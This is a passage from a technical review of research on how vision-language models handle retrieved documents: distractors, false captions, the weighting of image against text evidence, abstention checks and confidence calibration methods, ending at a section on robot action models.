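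With the severe prompt, all four models gave more wrong answers with distractors than with no documents, which suggests another cause. Without a strict instruction, models seem to answer freely from memory, and irrelevant documents may lead them to check whether the documents contain the answer. A strict instruction largely stops them from answering from memory, so the documents become the main source of error. The paper does not test this explanation.

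It would also fit an older result that seems to show the opposite. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval made models decline less in text-only tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The models in VLM-DeflectionBench also declined most questions without documents when given the severe prompt. Many of the texts retrieved in *Sufficient Context* contained the answer, so some of the drop was an improvement.

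A distractor's content also matters. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small text-only models that were allowed to decline to answer. When the retrieved passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first reduced the share of questions they answered only from 41.6% to 37.8%.

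Setiawan also had the models decline when the passages led to a different answer from the one they gave from memory. This reduced the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3%, but they also answered only 33.4% of the questions with good passages, down from 79.3%.

With pictures, the same document can be either kind of distractor. A passage about a lookalike frog merely lacks the answer if the model correctly identifies the frog in the picture, but supports a wrong answer if it doesn't. Distractors are therefore likely to do the most harm when the object is unfamiliar, though VLM-DeflectionBench does not separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

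### More distractors

Moratelli and colleagues also varied the number of distractors in the mixture from one to ten. Ovis2-16B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 35.9%, and its wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 57.6%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 18.3%, while the share of questions it declined rose only from 52.0% to 55.9%. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 27.4%, but its wrong answers stayed between 9% and 15%, so it mostly declined the questions it could no longer answer.

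This is an argument for giving a model fewer documents, but the experiment always included the supporting ones. In a real search, a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right document.

The kind of distractor mattered most when the supporting evidence was a picture. Keye got 9.4% of these questions right and 71.4% wrong with picture distractors. With text distractors, it got 0.9% right and declined to answer 82.8%. The text mostly replaced Keye's wrong answers with refusals, although Moratelli and colleagues conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence.

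### The price of a wrong answer

Whether a cautious system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The CRAG-MM benchmark scores a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. A commercial system built on GPT-5 got 62.7% of questions right, refused 6.8% and got 30.5% wrong, scoring 32.2. The winner of a contest on the benchmark, a much smaller model trained for the task, got 29.3% right, refused 61.2% and got 9.6% wrong, scoring 19.7.

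If a wrong answer lost two points instead of one, GPT-5 would score 1.7 and the contest winner 10.1. The two systems would tie at a penalty of about 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues tested them on different parts of the benchmark, so the exact figure means little. But a wrong answer about whether a plant is edible surely does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, which may not be true for a question about a building's architect.

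### Newer models

The closest results for newer models come from tests on charts. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on figures from scientific papers. One test added false claims to the captions, much as a faulty search might supply the wrong caption. Both models described the charts about as well as they did with the original captions.

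The models differed much more when evidence was missing. The researchers blurred a label that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, then asked the models to identify it. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. In one chart, the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure.

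## When a document contradicts the image

The distractors in VLM-DeflectionBench did not support the right answer, but most did not contradict the picture either. A document can also contradict it, for example by calling a red bus blue. A VLM should then trust the photograph if it is sharp and the caption is doubtful, but the caption if it is clear and the photograph is too blurred to read. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (November 2026), Basavaraj and Chandel tested whether VLMs weigh the two sensibly.

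### Ordinary photographs and near-miss documents

Their benchmark, GIB-200K, has 200,000 questions about photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A third of the questions ask for an object ("What animal is shown in the image?"), a third for a colour, and a third for the position of one thing relative to another. The answers come from fixed lists, so a program can mark them.

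Each question has a correct document, either a COCO caption that mentions the answer or a sentence built from a template. To make a distractor, the researchers replaced the answer with a close alternative, so "A dog asleep on a sofa" might become "A cat asleep on a sofa". Only that word differs, so a model has to use the photograph to tell which document is right.

The researchers ran four open models on a fixed sample of 2,000 questions, under these conditions:

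- **Clean:** a sharp photograph and the correct document.
- **Distractors:** the correct document plus 1, 5 or 20 distractors.
- **Damaged image:** no documents, and a photograph with one of four levels of ordinary blur or two of motion blur, or a crop that shows 25% or 5% of the object.
- **Conflict:** a single false document.
- **Combination:** heavy blur and the correct document, with or without 20 distractors.

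In the table, accuracy under stress is the average over distractors, damaged images and conflict. The last column gives the share of answers, correct in the clean condition, that the model changed to match a false claim in the document.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under stress | ECE under stress | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7% | 59.9% | 0.21 | 34.8% |
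| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2% | 54.8% | 0.156 | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9% | 48.6% | 0.303 | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 92.5% | 41.3% | 0.20 | 71.4% |

The clean scores partly measure how well the models read, because the document contains the answer. The paper's later results imply that the models got only about 68% to 75% right with sharp photographs and no documents. The damaged images also came without documents, so removing the document accounts for about 20 points of the drop in accuracy on those images. With heavy blur and a correct document, accuracy was 95% to 97%, slightly higher than in the clean condition.

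Basavaraj and Chandel describe the abandoned answers as "illusorily grounded", meaning that they only seemed to rest on the image. That goes a little too far, because a model that adds up the evidence from the image and the document would use the image when the two agree and could still follow the document when they conflict.

The problem extends beyond small open models. On 500 of the questions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.8% with a correct document but 60.2% with a false one. It abandoned 34.1% of its correct answers, about the same share as InternVL3. The prompt required a single word or phrase, which left the model little room to point out the contradiction.

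### Why blur and distractors compound

| Model | No documents | Correct document | Plus 1 distractor | Plus 5 | Plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | about 73% | 92.7% | 81.2% | 69.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | about 75% | 94.2% | 80.0% | 58.4% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | about 75% | 93.9% | 75.9% | 54.4% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | about 68% | 92.5% | 70.1% | 38.1% | 20.2% |

With one distractor beside the correct document, the models did at least as well as with no documents. With five distractors, all four did worse than with no documents.

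Distractors reduced accuracy much more when the photograph was heavily blurred. For InternVL3, blur with a correct document raised accuracy by about 4 points, and 20 distractors with a sharp photograph lowered it by 44. If the two effects added up, the combination would have lowered accuracy by about 40 points, but it lowered it by about 83, to near 10%. The extra loss was 43 points for InternVL3, 33 for Qwen2-VL, 24 for LLaVA-1.6 and 17 for LLaVA-0.5B. It was smaller for the LLaVA models because the distractors alone had already removed most of their accuracy.

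Blur does little harm when the only document is correct, because the model can read the answer. When 21 documents disagree, only the photograph can show which one is right, and blur obscures it. A model that weighed the evidence sensibly would also lose accuracy, but probably less. The models got 44% to 50% right from the blurred photographs alone, and roughly 5% to 10% with the documents added. They may have treated 20 near-copies of a sentence as 20 separate pieces of evidence, though the study does not test this.

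### The ideal-observer test

These accuracy figures show which source determined the answer, but not whether it should have. To judge that, Basavaraj and Chandel borrowed a standard from research on how people combine sight and touch. The standard is an ideal observer, which measures the evidence from each source separately and adds the two.

The researchers asked each model to choose between the image's answer, a, and the document's claim, b. They measured its preference in log-odds:

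LO = ln(P(b) / P(a))

A positive number favours the document and a negative one favours the image. They took this measurement with the image alone, with the document and a blank grey image, with both, and with neither. The last one captures any preference for a word that exists before the model has any evidence, so they subtracted it from the others. For an ideal observer:

LO(both) − LO(neither) = [LO(image) − LO(neither)] + [LO(document) − LO(neither)]

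Writing y for the left side and x_I and x_T for the evidence from image and text, they then found the weights that best fitted each model's choices:

y = w_I × x_I + w_T × x_T

An ideal observer has a weight of 1 for both.

Suppose the image supports its answer with log-odds of 2.0, or about 7 to 1, and the document supports its claim with log-odds of 1.6, or about 5 to 1. The sum is −2.0 + 1.6 = −0.4, so the model should choose the image's answer. With weights of 0.6 for the image and 0.79 for the text, close to those of LLaVA-0.5B, the sum becomes −1.2 + 1.264 = 0.064, and the model narrowly favours the document's claim.

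| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight / image weight | Typical odds of choosing the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 3.72 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 2.71 |

Both LLaVA models over-weighted the text, InternVL3 over-weighted the image, and Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced. Weights below 1 can be appropriate. The ideal observer uses each source's log-odds unadjusted, but a model that is overconfident about each source alone would benefit from discounting both.

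Unequal weights change the choice only in close cases. At a text-to-image weight ratio of 1.32, a model wrongly chooses the document only if the image evidence is between 1 and 1.32 times as strong as the text evidence. The strength of the evidence must therefore also matter a great deal. LLaVA-1.6, for example, had higher odds of choosing the document than LLaVA-0.5B, despite a lower ratio.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) ran nearly the same test on newer open models and also reported how strong the evidence was. With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence in the four main models, probably because a sentence states its answer while a model has to interpret a picture. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 56% to 68% of the weight it gave images, but it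 still favoured the text on one set of street scenes and similar photographs, where the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong as the image evidence.

Their results also suggest that it is mostly smaller models that over-weight text. Across datasets, the ratio was 1.06–1.45 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 0.97–1.03 for the 7-billion-parameter version. For Gemma 3, it was 0.96–1.27 with 4 billion parameters and 0.80–0.90 with 12 billion.

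A weighted sum of the evidence explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the four main models' preferences, compared with 48% to 72% for an unweighted sum. In GIB-200K, the unweighted sum explained 35% to 56%.

An earlier paper, *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), found the same contrast between model families. When false text and a photograph led to different answers, LLaVA-NeXT-7B (also called LLaVA-1.6) gave the text's answer about 86% of the time and Qwen2-VL-7B 29%. Telling Qwen2-VL to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its preference for text only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2%.

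However, GIB-200K always puts the image before the documents, and the order can matter. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models one passage as text and a contradictory passage as a picture of text. On one dataset, eight of the 13 switched their overall preference when the order changed. InternVL3-8B strongly favoured the text when the image came first, although it favoured the image in GIB-200K. Pictures of text are very different from photographs, but these results are a reason not to treat a preference for the image as a fixed property of a model.

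### Trust in the text or preference for a word

A model might answer "truck" because the document says so, or because it tends to say "truck" when it has to choose between a truck and a bus. To tell these apart, the researchers paired each conflict with its reverse. For example, they paired a photograph of a bus and a document that says "truck" with a photograph of a truck and a document that says "bus". A model that follows the text answers "truck" and then "bus", while one that follows the image answers "bus" and then "truck". A model that tends to say one word gives the same answer both times.

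| Model | Followed the text in both | Followed the image in both | Gave the same word in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% |

A one-way test would have counted about half of the same-word pairs as following the text, because in each such pair one of the two answers matches the image. Basavaraj and Chandel write that it would have counted all of them.

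Those pairs may also overstate the preference for a word, because one photograph may be easier to read than the other. If the bus is obvious in the first photograph and the truck is half hidden in the second, a model could reasonably follow the image the first time and the document the second, and say "bus" both times.

### Checking the answer with and without the document

The researchers propose adapting Setiawan's check to questions about images. If removing the documents changes the model's answer, the documents are suspect. This needs no training, but in ordinary use it needs a second call to the model. If the answers differ, the system can decline to answer, fall back on the image-only answer, or keep whichever answer has higher confidence.

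The next table shows the results of declining to answer. "82% of 62%" means that the model answered 62% of the questions and got 82% of those right.

| Model | False document, no check | With check | 20 distractors, no check | With check | Correct document and heavy blur, no check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 54% | 82% of 62% | 49% | 85% of 53% | 97% | 96% of 46% |
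| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44% | 82% of 52% | 37% | 81% of 43% | 97% | 97% of 51% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32% | 81% of 39% | 28% | 79% of 34% | 95% | 93% of 50% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 24% | 66% of 35% | 20% | 66% of 28% | 95% | 92% of 47% |

When the document was false, the check cut InternVL3's wrong answers from 46% of all questions to about 11%, while right answers fell only from 54% to about 51%. The check removes few right answers in this case because a model that answers correctly despite a false document is usually relying on the image, so it gives the same answer without the document.

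When the document was correct and the image badly blurred, the check discarded about half of the questions, and the model would have got nearly all of those right. Even with sharp photographs and correct documents, the share of questions answered correctly would drop from about 93% to at most 68–75%, because the check keeps a right answer only if the model also gives it from the image alone.

Falling back on the image when the two answers disagree is the same as ignoring the document, because the system gives the image-only answer whether or not they agree. This raised accuracy by 19 to 44 points when the documents were false, but lowered it from 95–97% to 44–50% when the image was heavily blurred and the document was correct.

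Keeping the more confident answer was the best compromise. It raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points with a false document and by 18 to 42 points with 20 distractors, and lowered it by only 3 to 9 points with heavy blur and a correct document. Unlike the fallback, it can follow a clear document when the model's confidence in its reading of the image is low. It depends on the model being less confident when it can't make out the picture, which seems to have been true often enough for blurred photographs of familiar things.

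### Objects the model does not know

GIB-200K's object questions cover common categories, with no rare objects, and LLaVA-style models saw some of the COCO photographs in training. The four open models are old and small, and the researchers compressed the three larger ones to 4-bit precision. The documents are artificial, since a real search would rarely return 20 copies of a caption with one word changed. It would return longer texts that differ in style and reliability, which might make a false one easier to detect.

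The additive rule may well apply to unfamiliar objects. Barua and colleagues fitted their weights using blurred images and scrambled text, then used the same weights to predict preferences almost as well with blacked-out pixels and vaguer text. This suggests that damage changes the strength of the evidence but barely changes the weights. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with pictures of coloured shapes. The more uncertain a model was about one source relative to the other, the less often it followed that source.

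If a model's confidence is correctly low for an object it can't identify, weighting the image and the document better would not protect it from a false document. With image evidence of 0.3 and document evidence of 1.6, the document still outweighs the image under InternVL3's weights, by 0.98 to 0.27 after weighting. An ideal observer would also follow the document. Only a better search or declining to answer would protect the model.

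Models often get only weak evidence from medical images. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), accuracy on X-rays fell to between 0.17 and 0.34 when the clinical text conflicted with the image. Replacing the X-ray but keeping the text had a much smaller effect. It lowered the accuracy of MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, only from 0.76 to 0.72. The strongest commercial models read the images better but still relied heavily on the text when the two conflicted.

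The WorldVQA results point to a different danger, that a model confident in the wrong name may overrule a correct document. The ideal-observer test would not flag this error, because it takes the model's own reading of the image as given. A model could call hemlock "wild carrot", overrule a document that correctly identifies it, and still be judged to have weighted the image and the document perfectly.

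The with-and-without check would also reject correct answers in the cases where retrieval helps most. If a model misnames a rare bird on its own but names it correctly with a document, the two answers differ and the system declines to answer. Keeping the more confident answer would help only if the model had low confidence in the wrong name.

Such caution can reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest entry built for CRAG-MM, whose photographs include rare things. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters answered each question with and without retrieved text, and the system replied "I don't know" if the answers disagreed or failed a further check. In a local test, the model alone got 25.0% right and 59.6% wrong, while the full system got 14.4%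 right and 2.9% wrong, and declined to answer 82.7%. The percentages fit a test of only 104 questions, so the full system gave about 15 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The results do not isolate the effect of comparing the two answers, because a version with neither check still declined 95% of the questions.

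## Making the confidence score take the retrieved evidence into account

Retrieved material can help set a model's confidence as well as improve its answer. High confidence is reasonable when a photograph closely matches several library pictures with the same label, and confidence should be low when the photograph matches nothing in the library. The apple-leaf system lost track of how close the matches were when it turned the similarities into shares of a vote, but other systems try to include this information in the score.

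### Four agents and a debate

Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Refine and Align*, describe AlignVQA, in which several VLMs answer a question and then argue about the answers. It works as follows:

1. Four small VLMs answer the question, each with a different prompt. One reasons step by step, one breaks the question into smaller ones, one writes out background knowledge first, and one uses search.
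2. The confidence in each answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. A new group of agents, all running on Microsoft's Phi-4, takes over. Each agent receives one of the answers to defend, and answers that more of the first four agents gave are more likely to come up.
4. The agents write arguments for their answers and rate one another's arguments. A search agent helps check the facts.
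5. Each agent reads one argument for its answer and one against, along with the ratings, and then gives a final answer.
6. The most common final answer wins. Its confidence is the average confidence of the agents that chose it.

In the paper's example, three agents identify a fish as a cardinalfish, with confidences of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.95, and one identifies it as a black howler, a monkey, with a confidence of 0.90. Choosing the answer with the highest average confidence would give black howler. The debate ends with cardinalfish, but so would a simple vote among the first four agents, and the paper gives no results for such a vote.

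### The AlignCal loss

Pandey and colleagues also fine-tuned the first four agents with a new loss, AlignCal. A loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce. For one question it is:

L = p_y × (1 − p_max) + (1 − p_y) × p_max

Here p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and p_max is the highest probability it gives to any answer. On a yes-or-no question, the penalty for choosing an answer with probability 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if the answer is right and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 if it is wrong.

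The AlignCal loss penalizes confident errors, but a model doesn't minimize it by giving its real chance of being right. Suppose "yes" is correct for 70% of a group of questions that look alike to the model. The average loss is 0.468 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, but only 0.30 if it gives "yes" a probability of 1. By itself, AlignCal would therefore push the model towards certainty.

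The researchers combine AlignCal with focal loss, an existing method that gives little weight to questions the model already answers confidently. The extended version of the paper, *Refine and Align* (2025), reports results for different AlignCal weights, using Google's Gemma 3 4B on medical images. With focal loss alone, ECE was 0.178. Adding AlignCal lowered it to 0.140 at a weight of 1 and 0.137 at 2, but raised it to 0.188 at 3 and 0.197 at 4.

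### Training compared with debate

The researchers tested the system on yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a set of medical images, and on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Set-up | VQA-RAD accuracy | VQA-RAD ECE | ScienceQA accuracy | ScienceQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 59.4% | 0.375 | 71.0% | 0.398 |
| Gemma, focal loss | not given | 0.178 | not given | 0.232 |
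| Gemma, focal loss and AlignCal | not given | 0.137 | not given | 0.058 |
| Debate, untrained agents | 65.7% | 0.146 | 72.8% | 0.270 |
| Debate, focal loss | 68.5% | 0.073 | 74.4% | 0.180 |
| Debate, focal loss and AlignCal | 68.2% | 0.098 | 76.1% | 0.055 |

On ScienceQA, training accounted for nearly all of the improvement, lowering Gemma's ECE to 0.058 without a debate. Debate among the trained agents lowered it slightly further, to 0.055. On VQA-RAD, debate helped more, but agents trained with focal loss alone did better than those trained with both focal loss and AlignCal. The lowest ECE there, 0.041, came from a debate among untrained agents followed by Dirichlet calibration, a form of rescaling.

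Using Gemma as the starting point also makes the debate look more effective, because Gemma was the worst calibrated of the four models on VQA-RAD. Phi-4 alone had an ECE of 0.134 there, slightly better than the untrained debate. Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone was right 69.0% of the time, more often than any version of the debate. Extra rounds of debate raised ECE from 0.146 to 0.188, and even a single round took 40 seconds per medical question and 120 seconds per science question.

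It is hard to tell what search contributed. In the extended version, the search agent has an ECE of 0.105, close to the 0.100 of the agent that reasoned step by step. Neither version describes what the agent searched or reports a test that removed only search. The paper also does not report AUROC or include tests on unfamiliar objects, and the training questions came from the same two datasets as the test questions.

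### Scoring a name by its nearest pictures

Hariharan, Xu and Yan (2026), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference*, make retrieval central to the score. Their library holds about 130,000 labelled pictures from ImageNet-100, a set of 100 categories, and they tested the system on 5,000 other pictures from the same set. The system uses ResNet-50 to find the five library pictures most similar to the new one. Each of the five gets a weight that rises steeply with its similarity sⱼ:

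wⱼ = exp(20 × sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(20 × sₘ)

The category with the most weight becomes the prediction. If E is that category's share of the weight and s̄ is the average similarity of the five pictures, the reliability score is:

R = 0.6 × E + 0.4 × min(s̄ / 0.8285, 1)

Unlike the apple-leaf vote, this score falls when the library pictures are only weakly similar to the query image. For a photograph of a great white shark, all five neighbours showed the same species, with an average similarity of 0.94, so R was 1. For a blurred flock of birds, the neighbours included a goose, a crane and a magpie, and R was 0.59.

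The system then accepts the prediction, offers it with caution or does not name a category. It accepts the prediction only if the score is at least 0.85, similarity is high and there is little disagreement among the neighbours. LLaVA adds a description of the picture to the result.

The system makes its prediction from five retrieved pictures and uses the same five to score that prediction, so the score does not check a VLM's answer. If the search returns five pictures of the wrong bird, the prediction will be wrong but the score will be high. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the score as a measure of how good the retrieved pictures are.

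The system was right on 85.84% of the pictures when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it answered 89.04% of them and was right on 88.88% of those. It declined 548 pictures, of which it would have got 213 wrong and 335 right. That left 495 of its original 708 errors.

This test seems to have used only the two similarity thresholds. The full rule would not have accepted 269 of the 495 accepted errors, because their scores were below 0.85, but the paper does not report how many correct answers it would also hold back. The researchers set the similarity thresholds using the test pictures, which may have improved the results a little.

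The paper reports that ECE fell from 7.40% to 5.87%, but both figures must be too low, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That gap was 6.7 points for the accepted predictions, which had an average score of 95.6% and an accuracy of 88.9%, and the averages for all 5,000 pictures imply a gap of about 8.2 points. The paper gives no AUROC. The counts imply an AUROC of about 0.61 if the decision to answer or decline is the only signal, though the full score may do better.

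### Borrowing captions from similar images

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a method that can judge answers from any VLM. The simple starting version, PAPSP, uses a separate CLIP-type model to turn the image and the VLM's answer into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. If the similarity is below a threshold, the system declines to answer.

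This score is unreliable because the similarity between a picture and its correct label varies a lot, both within a category and between categories. The improved version, MA-PAPSP, adds a collection of captioned pictures. It finds the captions that best fit the new image, averages their lists of numbers and compares the VLM's answer with that average:

t = Σᵢ (gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ) × e(captionᵢ)

score = cos(t, e(answer))

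Here e turns text into numbers, and gᵢ measures how well caption i matches the image. Averaging makes the result depend less on the wording of any one caption. MA-PAPSP then compares the score with the scores of alternative answers, which are the other labels for classification and versions of the caption with different nouns, such as "dog" in place of "cat", for captions.

Sarkar and colleagues report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) rather than ECE or AUROC. AURC is the average error rate as the system goes from answering only its most confident cases to answering all of them. Both versions of the score apply to the same answers, so a lower AURC means the score better separates right answers from wrong ones.

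The table shows AURC for three classification tests with different collections.

| Collection | Flowers | Pets | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PAPSP) | 0.074 | 0.169 | 0.113 |
| Training pictures from the same dataset | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| About 15 million general pictures | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| Flower pictures only | 0.062 | 0.228 | 0.232 |

A collection from the same source as the test images worked best overall, but a large general one also helped on all three tests. The size of the benefit is less certain because, in a separate test of the method's components, the version without retrieval had an AURC of 0.172 on flowers instead of 0.074, even with the same scoring model.

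General pictures helped much less with chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-VL 7B wrote the captions, and a general-purpose model scored them. On the CheXpert set, AURC was 0.264 without retrieval, 0.252 with general pictures and 0.137 with other CheXpert images. X-rays from a different collection, MIMIC-CXR, worked just as well, at 0.134. Retrieval therefore needed the right kind of image, even if it came from a different source.

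### Uncertainty measures with a document in the prompt

Adding retrieved text to the prompt changes the token probabilities that many confidence scores rely on. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) tested whether existing confidence measures still worked. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B answered questions from Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, with one retrieved Wikipedia passage in each prompt. The models answered only about 14% of the questions correctly.

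| Measure | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | How improbable ten sampled answers are | 0.752 |
| Eccentricity | How much ten sampled answers differ | 0.702 |
| P(True) | The model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.653 |
| Image perturbation | How much the output changes when a black image replaces the photograph | 0.369 |
| LARS, as published | A small language model that reads the question, the answer and its token probabilities | 0.730 |
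| LARS, retrained | The same, trained on answers from these tests | 0.843 |
| LeMUQ | The researchers' own measure | 0.880 |

The ordinary measures remained somewhat useful, but image perturbation did worse than chance. It treats an answer as doubtful if removing the picture barely changes the answer, which makes sense when the picture is the only evidence. When the prompt also includes a passage, a right answer may come mostly from the text, so it would barely change without the picture.

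Binz and colleagues conclude that standard measures get worse as the documents get better. Their tables support this for LARS. With the correct passage instead of no passage, the published version's AUROC fell in three of four comparisons, for example from 0.745 to 0.674, and the retrained version's fell in all 12. The paper doesn't report how predictive entropy, eccentricity, P(True) or image perturbation perform without documents.

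LeMUQ extends the with-and-without-document check. It computes the probability of the model's answer in four conditions: with the question, image and passage, without the image, without the passage, and with only the question. A small language model takes these probabilities, along with the question, passage and answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. It can therefore use a large drop in probability from one condition to another, even if the answer would stay the same.

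Most of LeMUQ's advantage over the published LARS comes from training on similar answers. Retraining LARS on such answers raised AUROC by about 11 points, and LeMUQ added about 4 more. The four conditions overlap a good deal, since leaving out any one of them lowered AUROC by less than a point on average.

Training on one dataset and testing on the other lowered AUROC. For LLaVA on Encyclopedic-VQA, LeMUQ's AUROC fell from 0.855–0.871 to 0.646–0.720 when it was trained on InfoSeek questions instead. LeMUQ still beat retrained LARS in that test, but it usually did worse than LARS when the training answers came from Qwen and the test answers from LLaVA. The paper does not report ECE, so it is unclear whether LeMUQ's scores are well calibrated.

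### What noisy passages do to stated confidence

None of these studies measured how bad passages affect a model's stated confidence. The best evidence comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, who tested only text. They gave models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the extra passages contradicted the right one by supporting a wrong answer, ECE rose sharply and AUROC fell, but average confidence stayed about the same. Passages unrelated to the question raised average confidence, even though they added no evidence and the right passage was still there. They also lowered AUROC, so confidence became less informative. If VLMs behave the same way, a search that returns pictures of the wrong objects could make a model more confident.

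Liu and colleagues then trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to assess the passages before stating confidence. The model marks whether each passage can answer the question, then whether the passages agree, before giving its answer and confidence. If the passages conflict or none of them helps, it should rely on what it learned in earlier training. The researchers had each model write several responses to questions from HotpotQA. They kept the responses that assessed the passages correctly, then selected those whose confidence best matched whether the answer was correct, which left about 2,000 examples for training.

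| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 |

Averaged over four sets of questions, both measures improved for every model. When Llama was trained on the answers and confidence scores without the passage judgments, its ECE was 0.353 and its AUROC 0.686, so a good part of its gain comes from learning to judge the passages. ECE also improved when the passages came from a real search of Wikipedia instead of from Gemini. AUROC rose much less consistently with the Wikipedia passages, from 0.616 to 0.812 for Llama but only from 0.684 to 0.685 for the DeepSeek version of Llama.

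### Objects with no match in the collection

People are most likely to want retrieval for rare objects, which are also the ones a collection is most likely to lack. Hariharan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an airplane, when their library had no airplanes. The most similar pictures in the library showed a crane, a tiger shark, a kite, a goose and a hammerhead shark. Because the similarities were low and the labels differed, the system did not name a category.

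An object whose category is missing from the library would be harder to catch if it looks like one of the categories included. Suppose the system retrieves five geese for a picture of an unfamiliar waterbird, with an average similarity of only 0.62, about as low as for a badly blurred car in the paper. All five results have the same label, so R = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.62 / 0.8285, or about 0.90. The weak similarity stops the system from accepting "goose" outright, but the published rule still lets it offer "goose" with caution. Removing some categories from the library and testing the system on pictures of them would show how often this happens, but the researchers did not do so.

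MA-PAPSP has no such similarity threshold. It always averages the captions it finds, using weights that add up to 1 however poor the matches are. This probably explains why retrieving from a collection of flowers made its scores for pets and human actions worse than no retrieval.

Sarkar and colleagues tested unfamiliar categories by leaving 20% of the categories out of the list of possible answers, so any name the classifier gave to those pictures was wrong. With their larger scoring model, retrieval lowered AURC from 0.088 to 0.054 on flowers, from 0.112 to 0.101 on pets and from 0.130 to 0.119 on human actions. But a category missing from the list of answers may still be in the collection searched for captions. The researchers do not say whether they removed those categories from it, and their usual collection of 15 million pictures very likely includes many common flowers and pets. The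 test therefore shows that retrieved captions can help reject a wrong name when the right one is available to the search, but not what happens when the search has nothing suitable to find.

Binz and colleagues used a collection that contained a supporting article for every question, although the search often failed to find it. They do not report separate results for right and wrong passages. When they tested the measures with no passage, retrained LARS beat LeMUQ in 11 of 12 comparisons. A system that discards poor search results might therefore need a different confidence measure for questions left without a passage.

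NOVA's rule for this situation is that the model should ignore the passages and answer from memory. That is reasonable for a text question if the model's confidence in its memory is sound. With a photograph of a rare plant, the model would fall back on its own identification, and the WorldVQA results show how overconfident that can be. A version for images would also need training examples in which the search finds nothing useful and the model misidentifies the object, so that it learns to state low confidence in such cases.

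## Robots that must judge their own chance of success

A person can check a model's answer about a plant before acting on it, but a robot acts on its own reading of the scene. Some robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, which are VLMs adapted to output movements instead of text. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and outputs a small movement. It then receives a new image and outputs the next movement, repeating this until the task ends.

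The robot has to judge how likely a whole sequence of movements is to succeed, and an early mistake affects the later steps. If it mistakes the tomato soup for the alphabet soup, it can make every later movement smoothly and still fail. But it also has time to pause before it touches anything, or to hand the task to a person.

### Confidence from action probabilities

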